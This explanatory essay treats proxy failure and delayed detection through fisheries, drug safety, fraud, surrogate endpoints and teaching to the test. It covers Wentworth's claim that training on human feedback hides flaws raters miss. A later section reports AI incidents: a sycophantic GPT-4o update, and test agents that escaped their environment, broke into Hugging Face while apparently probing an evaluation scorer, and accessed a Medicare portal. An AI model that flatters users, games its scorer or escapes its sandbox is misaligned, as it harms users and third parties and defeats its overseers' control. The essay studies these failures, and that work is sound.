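People may stop seeing a loss as a loss, even if it is large and somebody has recorded it. Each generation takes the natural world it grew up with as normal, although that world is already poorer than the one before it. The marine biologist Daniel Pauly coined the term "shifting baselines" for this in 1995, and *Shifting baselines* (Jackson, Alexander and Sala, 2011) applies it to ocean fisheries.

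Old fishers of Gulf grouper, a large fish of Mexico's Pacific coast, had caught up to 25 times as many on their best day as young fishers had on theirs. Someone who has fished for fifty years has had more chances at an exceptional day, which explains part of the gap but is unlikely to explain a factor of 25. Few of the young fishers realised that large species had ever been common, even though anyone could have learned this by asking the older fishers, who were still alive.

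Laws can contain the same mistake. Some require fish populations to recover to their level of twenty years ago, when overfishing had already depleted them. A manager who meets that target can honestly report success even though the population may still be depleted.

A company can lose its baseline much faster. Suppose the share of support problems that stay solved drops by one percentage point each quarter, and managers always compare a quarter with the one before. Each drop is well within the usual fluctuation, but after five years the share has fallen by 20 points. By then many of the staff will have joined during the decline and may think the current level is normal for customer support.

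### Wentworth's argument against relying on trial and error

Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, uses leaded petrol as one step in a broader argument about advanced AI. In most technical fields, people try a design, see what goes wrong and try again. He calls this the iterative design loop and accepts that it usually works. If it also works for AI, people will probably fix problems as they arise, so he thinks researchers who want to prevent a catastrophe should concentrate on cases where it fails.

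Rewarding people for reducing the number of recorded problems can hide failures that would otherwise have shown in the records. Wentworth imagines a software executive who pays developers for every change that reduces the error messages on his dashboard. The developers may fix a few faults, but they will also stop their programs from reporting errors, and customers will go on suffering from faults that nobody in the company can see. This can happen without anyone intending it, because the scheme rewards any change that lowers the number of messages. So someone who has correctly judged that a failure would be visible may need to judge again once people start to optimise the record it would have appeared in.

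Wentworth argues that reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's outputs and developers train it towards higher ratings, has the same effect. The company tuned its support assistant in much the same way. Training removes the problems that raters notice and favours behaviour whose problems they systematically overlook. He expects this even of fairly weak models, because it depends on what raters miss and doesn't require a model able to deceive them.

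The loop also fails if nobody knows what to look for. In another of Wentworth's examples, someone asks an AI system for a cheap fusion generator that he can build in his garage. It works as promised, and he publishes the plans. He never thinks to ask whether the design could easily be turned into a bomb, and testing how well it generates power would not have prompted him to. A warning might not have been enough either. Wentworth pictures a medieval lord whose enemy is making gunpowder. One adviser could tell the lord that the powder will explode while a rival claims that the mixing is a ritual for seeing distant places, and the lord would know too little to judge who is right. He could hire an expert, but he would need some expertise to choose a good one.

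Wentworth considers the objection that organisations hide problems from themselves all the time, yet humanity is still here. He replies that the hidden problems often come out only after a disaster, and that people have survived these disasters because killing everyone was hard with twentieth-century technology. On his view, history shows that past failures were survivable, but it gives much less reason to think that people caught them in time.

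### Replies to Wentworth

Some critics argue that a loop can partly work. In their view, training on human feedback fixes some problems and hides others, and whether it does more good than harm may depend on how hard the remaining problems are. If AI safety is only moderately difficult, some extra trial and error could be enough to solve it. Wentworth answered that companies will fix the faults customers easily notice anyway, because they want to sell their products, so safety researchers add little by working on the same faults. He thinks it would be a remarkable coincidence if commercial effort fell just short and a little more of the same work was enough. This is a judgement about how likely different levels of difficulty are, which he supports mostly with analogies, and his critics have a different hunch.

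Another reply is that feedback comes in degrees, and people can often improve it. Under the sample-size rule, a firm that can put 102,000 people in each group can detect a half-point drop in the share of customers who stay, while a firm limited to 10,000 cannot. eBay had practically no evidence about its brand adverts, then got good evidence by turning them off for a while. Wentworth agrees that making hidden problems visible is one of the main approaches, and says this is why he values interpretability research, which studies what happens inside AI models. The reply is weaker when nobody has thought of the harm, because a larger sample makes estimates more precise only for things somebody has decided to record.

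Even if people must get advanced AI right on the first critical try, they can still learn something beforehand. Researchers can build small models that fail in known ways and practise detecting the failures, instead of waiting for faults in products that people already use. Engineers in other fields do this routinely. How much this helps depends on whether the practice failures resemble the critical one. For example, the additive that caused the refinery deaths of 1924 later harmed the public through exhaust, but better ventilation in the plant would have protected only the workers.

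*Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?* (2025) considers the dispute for an AI system that is mostly corrigible, meaning that it lets people correct it or shut it down, but that has flaws left by its training. The essay grants nearly all of Wentworth's dangers. Of these, it guesses that sudden jumps in ability have a 25% chance of ruining the project, deception 50%, and confusion about the goal 70%. If these are independent, the chance of escaping all three is 0.75 × 0.5 × 0.3, or about 11%. The essay calls the whole approach reckless and disputes only that anyone can know in advance that it must fail. In the discussion below the essay, its author adds a comparison with a student who passes one algebra test after another. She might be cheating or have learned a few tricks, but each pass is still evidence that she understands algebra.

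Wentworth replied that people who rely on such indirect evidence usually aren't measuring what they think they are. If they misunderstand how the test relates to the thing they care about, a good result may not even move their beliefs in the right direction. eBay's experience with ads on searches for its own name fits this, since more clicks seemed to show that the ads were increasing sales when they added almost none. But the eBay researchers discovered this with a better test, so the example also supports the critics.

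The two sides come closest to agreeing on when markets give useful feedback. Wentworth accepts that they can if a fair number of customers can recognise a problem. Customers can spot a double charge themselves, but most would need someone who understands tariffs to tell them that theirs is slightly too expensive.

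## Estimating how long failures take to surface and how many never do

The typical delay among known failures of similar proxies will usually underestimate how long a failure would take to surface, because it leaves out failures that never surface and those that will but haven't had time to. If the support company began tuning on ratings three years ago, none of its known failures from that tuning can have taken five years to surface, even if five-year delays are common.

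Early in the AIDS epidemic, doctors could estimate how long the illness took to develop from patients who had caught the virus from a blood transfusion on a known date. But these patients had all fallen ill within a few years of infection, and most infected people took much longer, so a simple average of the known cases was far too low.

### A model of surfacing time

Let s be the share of failures that never surface, and suppose the rest surface at a constant rate h. A constant rate means that a failure that has stayed hidden for three years is as likely to surface next month as one that began yesterday. Then:

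share surfaced by time t = (1 − s) × (1 − e^(−ht))

The factor 1 − s is the share of failures that can surface. If these surface at a constant rate h per year, a fraction e^(−ht) of them is still hidden after t years, and the average delay is 1/h years.

If s is 0.4 and h is 0.25 a year, 40% of failures never surface and the rest take four years on average to do so. After four years, e^(−ht) is e^(−1), or 0.37, so the share surfaced is 0.6 × (1 − 0.37), or 38%. Out of 100 failures that began on the same day, 38 have surfaced by then, another 22 will surface later, and 40 never will.

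An analyst who studied only the 38 known failures would find a median delay of about a year and a half, but the median among all 60 that eventually surface is 2.8 years. It takes 7.2 years for half of the full hundred to surface, and this would never happen if more than half of all failures were silent.

### How far a clean record should reassure

Suppose that experience with similar proxies suggests a 30% chance that a particular proxy has failed, and four years then pass without any sign of trouble. Out of 1,000 proxies like this one, 300 have failed and 700 are sound. By the fourth year, 114 of the 300 failures have surfaced. That leaves 186 hidden failures among 886 proxies with clean records, so the chance that this one has failed is now 186/886, or 21%. (The calculation assumes that nobody wrongly blames a sound proxy.)

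Longer silence further lowers the chance that a proxy has failed, but never below about 15%, because once every failure that can surface has done so, 120 silent failures remain among the 820 proxies with clean records. Endless silence multiplies the odds of failure by s, the share of failures that never surface. If 90% of failures were silent, even endless silence would lower the chance only from 30% to 28%.

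A short record makes s hard to estimate. With s = 0.4 and h = 0.25, failures at first surface at a rate of 15 per hundred a year, the same rate as if none were silent and h were 0.15. The table compares the two cases, again starting from a 30% chance of failure.

| Years of silence | Failures surfaced (40% silent) | Chance this proxy has failed | Failures surfaced (none silent) | Chance this proxy has failed |
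|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13% | 27% | 14% | 27% |
| 4 | 38% | 21% | 45% | 19% |
| 10 | 55% | 16% | 78% | 9% |
| 20 | 60% | 15% | 95% | 2% |

Which case is true hardly matters after one year, but after twenty years the chance of failure is about seven times as high if 40% of failures are silent. So a manager who argues that a measure has worked for twenty years without trouble is relying heavily on a value of s, which can't be estimated from a clean record. It can't be estimated from a decline in new discoveries across a large group of proxies either, because discoveries decline whether people have found every failure or only the ones they are able to find.

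The constant rate is a simplification. Some failures are much easier to find than others and surface first, so the rate among those that remain will tend to fall. It also falls as evidence is lost. Harm that accumulates, as lead did, can instead raise the rate. The support company would therefore do better to estimate each kind of failure separately. Most double charges will surface within a few months. For failures where the assistant recommends a slightly too expensive tariff, s may be close to one, and a decade in which none surface would be almost no evidence that it recommends the right tariff.

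A lack of reported failures also counts as evidence only when someone could have noticed and reported them. If the assistant handled only a few hundred chats in its first year, or if nobody read the complaints, a year without reported failures provides little evidence.

### Delays in drug safety

Drug regulators keep unusually good records of harm that appears late, partly because they know every drug they have approved. From 2001 through 2010, the US Food and Drug Administration approved 222 new drugs and biological medicines. Over a median follow-up of 11.7 years, 71 of them (32%) had at least one serious safety event: a withdrawal over safety, a new boxed warning (the most prominent kind on a US drug label) or an official safety communication. The median time from approval to the first event was 4.2 years, and for a quarter of the affected drugs it was six years or more.

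These figures start from every approval, so they avoid the worst fault of a list of known failures. But the median still covers only drugs that had an event. A drug approved in 2010 whose first warning came fifteen years later would have counted as unaffected. The other 68% are a mixture of drugs that are as safe as they seemed and drugs whose harms nobody has noticed, and the regulator's records don't show which are which. So even a complete list of approvals gives no estimate of s.

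The measured delay also depends on what researchers count as an event. *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality*, a review of treatments first tested on small rodents, cites an older study in which half of all new boxed warnings came within seven years of a drug's introduction. That study put the chance of a new boxed warning or a withdrawal at 20% over 25 years. This is lower than the 32% above, even though the period is twice as long, partly because the older study didn't count safety communications.

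*Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* reports a much shorter delay. It covers 52 cancer drugs that the FDA approved from 2011 to 2020 through a faster route that allows approval based on a surrogate endpoint, an early measurement that stands in for a later outcome such as survival. Of these drugs, 36 had a later safety action, and the median time to the first was 2.2 years. The shorter delay doesn't show that problems with these drugs surface twice as fast, because most of the actions were additions to the ordinary warnings on the label, which regulators make more readily than they add a boxed warning, and slow problems had less time to appear in drugs approved near 2020.

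*Consequences to patients, clinicians, and manufacturers* examined a small set of very serious reactions. Researchers published descriptions of them a median of 7.5 years after the FDA approved the product.

Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson (2016), in *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions*, studied known failures by searching for every medicine that a manufacturer or regulator had taken off the market between 1950 and 2014 because of a suspected adverse reaction. The median time from launch to first withdrawal was 18 years for all the medicines they found and 10 years for those launched after 1960. When they analysed only the years 1990 to 2009, to compare their results with a Canadian study, the median was 3 years.

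Some of this drop may reflect real progress. Onakpoya and colleagues found that first reports of harm came sooner for more recent drugs, which they attribute to better monitoring and reporting and perhaps larger numbers of patients. But the list alone can't show how much of the drop is real, because it would show a similar trend even if monitoring had never improved. A medicine launched in 1955 could appear on the list even if it was withdrawn almost sixty years later, while one launched in 2005 could appear only if it was withdrawn within nine years.

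They also timed the discovery of a problem separately from the response to it. For medicines launched after 1960, the first published report of the reaction came a median of 4 years after launch, and the first withdrawal a median of 3 years after that report. Quicker reports didn't lead to quicker withdrawals. Of the 462 medicines, 179 were withdrawn in only one country. In some of these cases other countries had probably never approved the drug, which the researchers couldn't check, but in others patients elsewhere will have kept taking it.

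In 71% of cases the best evidence behind the withdrawal was case reports, in which doctors describe individual patients. They work well for detecting striking harms, such as sudden liver failure in a young patient, because the doctor has a reason to suspect the drug. If a drug made heart attacks slightly more common among elderly patients, no single doctor would notice. The list therefore probably overrepresents conspicuous failures, which tend to surface fastest.

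A late warning about a drug is not necessarily a proxy failure. Even an honestly designed and run trial of 3,000 people will usually miss a reaction that affects one person in 50,000. Such a trial gives incomplete information, but nobody has improved a measure at the expense of what it stood for. Drug records are useful here mainly as evidence of how long people take to detect harm when they are looking for it.

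### Fraud and emissions cheating

Unlike a drug reaction, a fraud has someone trying to hide it. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body for fraud investigators, regularly collects cases of people defrauding their employers. ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories. According to *New Report Sheds Light on Recent Fraud Trends*, a summary by the accounting firm Porte Brown, the median fraud in the report lasted 12 months. A third lasted less than six months, and 5% lasted more than five years. Losses were far larger in the longest cases.

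The constant-rate model fits these durations fairly well. If frauds came to light at a constant rate with a median of 12 months, 29% would end within six months and 3% would last longer than five years. The actual shares are both slightly higher, as one would expect if some frauds are clumsy and others well hidden. But the collection includes only frauds that somebody caught, so the same durations could arise whether organisations catch nearly all frauds or only a tenth of them.

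Changes over time are ambiguous for the same reason. ACFE's *Report to the Nations* (2020) gave a median duration of 14 months, while ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2024* (2024) gave 12. Organisations may have become quicker at detecting fraud. They may also have caught fewer of the old, well-hidden frauds, which would lower the median even though detection had got worse. Most of the cases are thefts of an employer's money or property, so they too are examples of delayed detection, not proxy failure.

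US regulators used a laboratory test as a proxy for the pollution a car emits on the road, and Volkswagen's emissions software caused that proxy to fail. Starting with the 2009 model year, Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that recognised the test and ran the pollution controls fully only during it. The cars passed while emitting far more nitrogen oxides in ordinary driving than the law allowed. Researchers at West Virginia University measured the difference by driving cars with portable equipment on board, and published their results in May 2014. The Environmental Protection Agency announced the violation in September 2015, about seven years after the first of these cars went on sale.

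The pollution harmed people's lungs throughout those years, but the harm, like that from leaded petrol, was too diffuse for any doctor to trace to one manufacturer. The failure surfaced because researchers took a measurement that Volkswagen hadn't prepared for. If they had tested other cars, or tested the same ones a few years later, the delay would have been longer. Seven years is therefore a poor guide to how long similar cheating usually lasts, and nobody knows how many manufacturers have cheated on tests that no one repeated on the road.

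### Estimating undetected fraud from Arthur Andersen's collapse

To estimate how many failures stay hidden, researchers need a group of cases examined much more thoroughly than usual. *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) uses a group from the aftermath of the Enron scandal. Enron was an American energy company that collapsed in late 2001 after hiding its losses. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, was one of the five largest accounting firms and also collapsed. Andersen's clients, about a fifth of large American public companies, had to find new auditors while journalists and investors searched their accounts for similar fraud.

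Dyck and colleagues used this to estimate what share of misconduct people normally detect:

1. They divided large companies into 353 that Andersen had audited in 2001 and 2,404 that it hadn't.
2. They counted only misconduct that began before the end of November 2001 and came to light between then and the end of 2003. Since companies didn't foresee the scandal, the new scrutiny couldn't have deterred them from this misconduct.
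3. They compared how often it came to light in each group. One of their measures was restatements, in which a company corrects its published accounts for something more serious than a clerical error. The published totals imply that 51 of the former Andersen clients had one, or 14.4%, against 117 of the others, or 4.9%.
4. They assumed that misconduct had been equally common in both groups. On that assumption, the gap comes entirely from the difference in scrutiny.
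5. They assumed that the extra scrutiny uncovered all the misconduct at former Andersen clients. The true rate would then be 14.4% in both groups, and ordinary scrutiny would have found 4.9/14.4 of it, or 34%.

On other measures, the detected share was 29% for securities fraud that an auditor exposed, 47% for securities fraud in general and 52% for misconduct that led the US financial regulator to act. Dyck and colleagues put most weight on restatements and auditor-exposed fraud, because a new auditor is well placed to find those. Together these give a best estimate of 33% detected (95% confidence interval 24% to 45%), which means about two frauds in three went undetected.

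They also used this figure to estimate how common fraud is. In an average year, about 3.4% of large companies were committing securities fraud that somebody later caught. Dividing by 0.33 implies that roughly 10% of companies were committing fraud, caught or not. That calculation applies a detection rate for accounting misconduct to a broader class of fraud. Using the 47% detection rate they found for the broader class would give 7%.

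Dyck and colleagues tested the assumption of equal misconduct, which may seem odd because Andersen had audited Enron. On eight measures for 1998 to 2000, they found no sign that Andersen's clients were worse. Some of the measures count only detected misconduct, so they would miss extra cheating by Andersen's clients if it also went undetected more often. Others are scores that predict manipulation from a company's published figures, and these were no higher for Andersen's clients.

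Leaving out one industry or region at a time barely changes the results for restatements. The estimate for auditor-exposed fraud is less stable because it depends on only 21 cases, 7 of them at former Andersen clients. Excluding communications and transport companies raises it from 29% to 59%.

The extra scrutiny probably missed some misconduct. If so, the true rate was higher than 14.4%, and ordinary scrutiny caught less than a third. Auditors and regulators probably also looked harder at other companies after Enron, which would narrow the gap between the groups and again make the estimated detection rate too high. Dyck and colleagues therefore treat one-third as an upper limit on detection.

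The estimated share of misconduct that normally goes undetected could also be too high. A new auditor who feared a scandal might have insisted on correcting accounts that were debatable but honest, and some of the extra restatements would then reflect caution. Dyck and colleagues accept that a restatement needn't involve fraud, and that even the securities frauds in their data are allegations that companies settled out of court.

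We also can't take two-thirds as the value of s, because the count stopped after 25 months and some of the missing frauds may have surfaced later. To examine this, Dyck and colleagues repeated the comparison for 2004 to 2006. If the scrutiny had only brought discoveries forward, fewer frauds should have been left to find at the former Andersen clients. They found no significant difference between the groups, and concluded that the scrutiny had exposed frauds that would otherwise have stayed hidden. This is some evidence that many frauds are silent, but the test is weak. Two of its measures include only about fifty cases each. Restatements were more numerous, and the former Andersen clients did have slightly fewer of them. Frauds that began after 2001 may also have blurred the comparison.

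Much of this misconduct was a proxy failure, unlike most of the cases in the ACFE reports. Investors use reported earnings as a proxy for a company's health, and managers whose pay depends on the share price can raise reported earnings without improving the company.

The support company could use the same method without waiting for a scandal. Suppose it picks 1,000 closed chats at random, follows each customer's bills and accounts for six months and finds 80 problems that didn't stay solved. If ordinary complaints reveal 20 per 1,000 over the same period, complaints catch at most a quarter of the problems. Random selection makes it safe to assume that the two groups of chats are alike. The company would still have to assume that its reviewers find everything, and a reviewer who checks only whether each bill is correct would miss every customer on a needlessly expensive tariff.

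### Delays in recent AI cases

AI companies have recently published dated accounts of several failures, one of which surfaced within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) recounts that the company began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. By Sunday, staff could see that something was wrong. The model had become sycophantic, flattering users, endorsing their doubts and encouraging anger and impulsive decisions. Staff changed its standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. OpenAI published the full explanation on 2 May, eight days after the release began.

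This was at least largely a proxy failure. The update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the signals that the model learned from. OpenAI's early assessment is that this and other changes weakened the main signal that had kept flattery in check. In an earlier statement, which Willison (2025) quotes, the company admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

OpenAI had tested the update on a small number of real users but missed the problem, because it judged the trial by ratings, preferences and usage, and the users liked the model. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company gave more weight to the users' approval. The failure surfaced only once the audience was far larger and people outside the company were reading the replies. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT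 each week.

The failure also surfaced quickly in large part because the change was abrupt and anyone could recognise the flattery by reading a few replies. If somebody left a job or stopped taking a medicine because the model encouraged it, the results would have taken much longer to appear, and few people would have traced them to one weekend's update. OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time before April, so a milder form may have been present for longer without prompting a withdrawal. The case therefore gives little reason to expect that people would quickly notice an assistant becoming slightly more flattering with each version.

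In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for cybersecurity skills escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* dates the attack to 11–13 July. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, and on 20 July OpenAI found that its agents were probably responsible. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that after an internal investigation, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials its agents had used, and learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them.

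Measured from the start of the attack, the delay was nine days. But CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* (2026) reports that the underlying behaviour emerged in OpenAI's research environment more than two months before the break-in, so the delay was over two months if measured from then. In the meantime, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the company missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. Because the same incident can count as quick or slow depending on the starting point, comparisons across cases need to measure each delay from the same kind of event.

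It is less clear whether this was a proxy failure. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI evaluation organisation METR with Redwood Research, found that the attack seemed to be mainly an attempt to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked. A test score is a proxy for skill, so the finding suggests that pursuing the score led the agents away from what OpenAI wanted. But the investigation covered only 26 June to 13 July, and the behaviour began in May. The dates are good evidence that detection was delayed, but pursuit of the score remains only a plausible explanation for the attack.

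Another incident took longer to surface. OpenAI's agents accessed a Medicare portal in June 2026, and the company learned of it in August, between one and three months later. The dates don't connect the access to a measure anyone was optimising, so the incident shows only a delay in detection.

The agents in the 2026 incidents had existed for only a short time, so their known failures are ones that surfaced quickly. These delays of days and months therefore don't show that AI failures surface faster than drug harms, which take years to produce a warning. If one of the agents' failures takes ten years to surface, nobody will be able to add it to the list until the mid-2030s.

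## Checking whether the measured outcome is itself a proxy

People can detect a proxy's failure only through an outcome they track, and that outcome may itself be a proxy. Suppose the support company stops relying on ratings and counts repeat contacts instead. Repeat contacts are better evidence, but the count excludes customers who give up, so the company still hasn't measured what it wants.

Two questions help with any outcome that people treat as the real one:

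1. What is it evidence for?
2. Could it improve while that gets worse?

If a measured outcome could realistically improve while the thing it stands for gets worse, the outcome is itself a proxy and can fail like any other. A low number of repeat contacts is evidence that problems stay solved, but the number would also fall if the company hid its contact page. A high retention rate is evidence that the company serves its customers well, but the rate would also rise if the company made cancelling harder.

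A strong correlation in past data isn't enough to answer the second question, because of Goodhart's law. Medical researchers have studied this problem in particular detail, since they often have to judge a drug before anyone knows whether it helps patients live longer.

### Surrogate endpoints and Prentice's criterion

A trial that waits for deaths can take many years and thousands of patients. Researchers therefore often use a surrogate endpoint, such as blood pressure or the size of a tumour, in place of the later outcome. In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice set out when this is safe. As *Informed decision‐making* explains, he required that a test of whether the treatment affects the surrogate should also be a valid test of whether it affects the true endpoint. *Carotid intimal-media thickness as a surrogate for cardiovascular disease events* lists four conditions that researchers use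 to check this:

1. The treatment affects the true endpoint.
2. The treatment affects the surrogate.
3. The true endpoint depends on the surrogate.
4. For patients with the same surrogate, the treatment makes no further difference to the true endpoint.

The fourth condition, the demanding one, is λ(t | S, Z) = λ(t | S), where λ is a patient's risk of the true endpoint at time t, S is the history of the surrogate up to then, and Z is the treatment. If the surrogate is blood pressure and the true endpoint is a stroke, patients with the same blood-pressure history must have the same risk of stroke whether they took the drug or a placebo. The condition would fail if the drug also made blood more likely to clot, because patients who took it would have more strokes than placebo patients with the same blood-pressure history.

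*Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* calls this a very high and probably unrealistic standard. Few treatments affect patients through only one measurable route. Checking the condition also requires data on the later outcome, which researchers had hoped not to wait for. They can check it on an old drug and hope the result applies to a new one, but a marker that meets the criteria for one treatment may fail them for another. Meeting the criteria also doesn't prove that the treatment's benefit works through the surrogate. According to *Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process*, the criteria don't account for common causes, such as a general frailty that worsens both the surrogate and the outcome. Economists rely on a similar condition when they combine several early measures into a forecast of a later outcome,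 called a surrogate index.

### The surrogate paradox

A treatment can improve a surrogate, and a better surrogate can go with better outcomes, while the treatment makes outcomes worse. Statisticians call this the surrogate paradox. *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) states it in terms of average causal effects (ACE) between a treatment T, a surrogate S and an outcome Y:

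ACE(T → S) > 0 and ACE(S → Y) > 0, but ACE(T → Y) < 0

A change can improve a surrogate and worsen the outcome even when the surrogate really does cause better outcomes. For example, the owners of a maths practice app might want students to gain marks on a test and use completed lessons as the early measure. Every student completes three lessons. Half already know the material and gain nothing from another lesson, while the other half gain one mark from each. The owners then add difficult puzzles. The stronger students enjoy these and complete two more lessons, but the weaker ones are discouraged and complete one fewer.

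- Average change in lessons: (2 − 1) / 2 = +0.5
- Average change in marks: (0 − 1) / 2 = −0.5

The owners could get this wrong even with excellent evidence. An experiment that gave every student one extra lesson would raise marks by 0.5 on average, and another would show that the puzzles raise the average number of lessons students do by 0.5. Multiplying the two results predicts a gain of a quarter of a mark, but the puzzles lower marks by half a mark. The prediction is wrong because the students who did more lessons weren't the ones who learn from them.

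No student in this example did more lessons and got lower marks, so the conflict appears only in the averages. In other cases, a surrogate can improve for people who are harmed, and *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers* (2026) credits Ma and colleagues with a method for bounding the share of such people. In the app that share is zero, so someone who checked only for them would have found nothing wrong.

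*Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) gives three conditions, from earlier work by Parast and colleagues, that together rule the paradox out:

- With or without the treatment, people with a higher surrogate tend to have outcomes at least as good as people with a lower one.
- Whatever level of the surrogate one picks, at least as many people exceed it with the treatment as without.
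- Among people with the same surrogate value, those who had the treatment tend to do at least as well as those who didn't.

The maths app fails the condition about levels. Before the change, every student completed at least three lessons, and afterwards only half did. The owners could have seen this in their usage data before anyone sat the test if they had looked beyond the average. The condition about people with the same surrogate value is harder to check because it concerns everything else the treatment does to them.

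### Heart-rhythm drugs that raised the death rate

After a heart attack, some people's hearts produce extra beats between the regular ones, and these people are more likely to die suddenly. In the 1980s many doctors prescribed drugs that suppress the extra beats. *Preliminary report* (1989), the first results from the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST), explains that doctors knew extra beats predicted sudden death but didn't know whether suppressing them reduced the risk.

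CAST admitted patients to its main comparison only if one of the trial drugs had suppressed their extra beats, then randomly assigned them to that drug or a placebo. The Heart Rhythm Society's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* reports 857 patients in the encainide comparison and 641 in the flecainide one. According to NEJM Journal Watch, 63 of the 755 patients on either drug (8.3%) died during an average follow-up of ten months, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%). Abnormal heart rhythms caused two-thirds of the deaths.

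The investigators had selected patients in whom the drugs worked on the surrogate, so a failure to affect it can't explain this result. The usual explanation is that the drugs suppressed the harmless extra beats but sometimes set off a rarer, fatal rhythm disturbance. Moricizine, the remaining drug, went on to a second trial. *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* reports that the investigators stopped that one early too, because too many patients died of heart problems in their first two weeks on the drug and a long-term benefit was unlikely.

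US regulators had approved encainide and flecainide in the mid-1980s, so it took a few years to learn that they were killing this group of patients. Doctors might never have noticed this in ordinary practice, because one who treated twenty such patients for ten months would have seen about one extra death, among people already at risk of dying. The trial could settle the matter because the harm was large. By the sample-size rule for comparing two groups, detecting a difference of 4.8 percentage points takes only about 380 patients in each group. If the drugs had raised the death rate from 3.5% to 4%, the investigators would have needed about 23,000 in each group, and doctors might still be prescribing the drugs for this purpose.

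### Cancer drugs approved on early measures

CAST compared the surrogate with deaths after doctors had adopted the drugs. The FDA's accelerated approval rules are meant to ensure that this comparison is made. After the FDA approves a drug based on a surrogate, often the share of patients whose tumours shrink, the company must run a further trial to confirm that patients benefit.

In *Clinical benefit and regulatory outcomes of cancer drugs receiving accelerated approval* (2024), Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff followed the cancer drugs that received accelerated approval from 2013 to 2017. They had more than five years of follow-up on 46 approvals, each for one drug in one kind of cancer. In 19 cases (41%), the confirmatory trial showed no improvement in survival or quality of life. Another 7 (15%) had no results yet. The remaining 20 (43%) had a demonstrated benefit, though OncLive reports that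 this figure may be too high because of how the researchers handled the trials that were still running.

These verdicts were slow. AACR's *Accelerated Approval of Cancer Drugs* (2024) reports that 22% of the 46 had left the market, while confirmatory trials for 15% were still running after a median of 6.3 years. The time to withdraw a drug without a benefit fell from 9.9 years for 2013 approvals to 3.6 years for 2017 approvals. Some of that fall may be real, but there had been less time for long delays to appear among the later approvals.

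Some of the drugs counted in the 41% may still be useful. A confirmatory trial can be too small to detect a modest gain in survival. Patients in the comparison group may also switch to the new drug when their cancer grows, which narrows the difference between the groups. Still, the tumours had responded well enough for approval in all 46 cases, and after five years fewer than half of the approvals had evidence of the benefit patients presumably cared about.

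Confirmation often meant checking one surrogate against another. Of 48 conversions from accelerated to regular approval, 29 relied on surrogate measures. One common measure in cancer trials is progression-free survival, the time a patient lives before the cancer grows. It is closer to survival than tumour shrinkage is, but a toxic drug could delay the cancer's growth and leave patients too weak for the next treatment. So someone who hears that a later trial "confirmed" a drug should ask what the trial measured.

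Survival does not measure quality of life. A drug that adds two months of life, mostly spent in hospital, improves survival, but some patients would reasonably refuse it. Liu and colleagues counted a drug as beneficial if it improved either survival or quality of life, so a drug could in principle qualify by improving one while worsening the other. The ASCO Post quotes their recommendation that confirmatory trials should be large enough to show gains in measures that matter to patients and families, including survival and quality of life. Cliff told AACR that he wanted "multiple endpoints pointed in the right direction".

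### Teaching that raises scores now and lowers them later

Exam scores are a proxy for knowledge, and performance in later courses can show whether the knowledge lasted. Carrell and West (2010), in *Does Professor Quality Matter?*, made this check at the US Air Force Academy, which is unusually well suited to it. The academy randomly assigns students to professors, so popular professors don't end up with the best students. All professors teaching a course use the same syllabus and exam. The follow-on courses are compulsory, so badly taught students can't drop out of the data by avoiding mathematics.

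When a professor's students did well in the introductory mathematics course, they tended to do significantly worse in later mathematics, science and engineering. Students of more experienced and more highly qualified professors scored lower at first but did better later. Students' evaluations of their professors predicted results in the current course but were poor predictors of results in the next one. The evaluations were a proxy for the exam, which was itself a proxy for lasting knowledge, and they were only weakly related to that knowledge.

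Carrell and West suggest a reason in a passage quoted in *student evaluations & college calculus at the USAFA* (2010). Professors see the exam before their students sit it, and must decide how much time to spend on things that raise the score but have little lasting value. The physicist Chad Orzel describes the negative correlation as small in *Faculty Evaluation Is Really Complicated*, a blog post about the study. The result therefore doesn't show that good exam results are a bad sign in an individual professor.

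Pressure to raise test scores can also help students. In the 1990s, Texas rated its public high schools partly on how many students passed state exams. In *School Accountability, Postsecondary Attainment, and Earnings*, Deming, Cohodes and colleagues used administrative records to follow these schools' students into adulthood. Schools at risk of the bottom rating, Low Performing, responded by raising exam scores. Their students were later more likely to attend college and complete a four-year degree, and they earned more at 25.

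By contrast, Deming and colleagues found that pressure to reach a higher rating had no overall effect on students' later lives, but the lowest-scoring students suffered large losses in education and earnings. A school could improve its rating without teaching anyone better by moving weak students into special education, where their scores didn't count. As with the maths app, an average effect near zero can conceal serious harm to the people who most needed help. Education Next (2015) therefore presented the findings to policymakers as mixed.

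The two studies are compatible, because whether a higher score goes with a better later outcome depends on how people raised the score. A failing school may have plenty of room to improve its ordinary teaching, while a professor who teaches the exam questions adds little that lasts. Both studies needed a later measure because these cases can't be told apart by the score alone.

The later measures are also proxies. A grade in a follow-on course is still a grade, although the introductory professors had little reason to distort it because it didn't count towards their own results. Earnings at 25 can mislead even though they are measured almost a decade after the exam. Someone training to be a doctor at that age may earn less than a classmate who left school for a job.

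### AI-assisted programming, from speed to use

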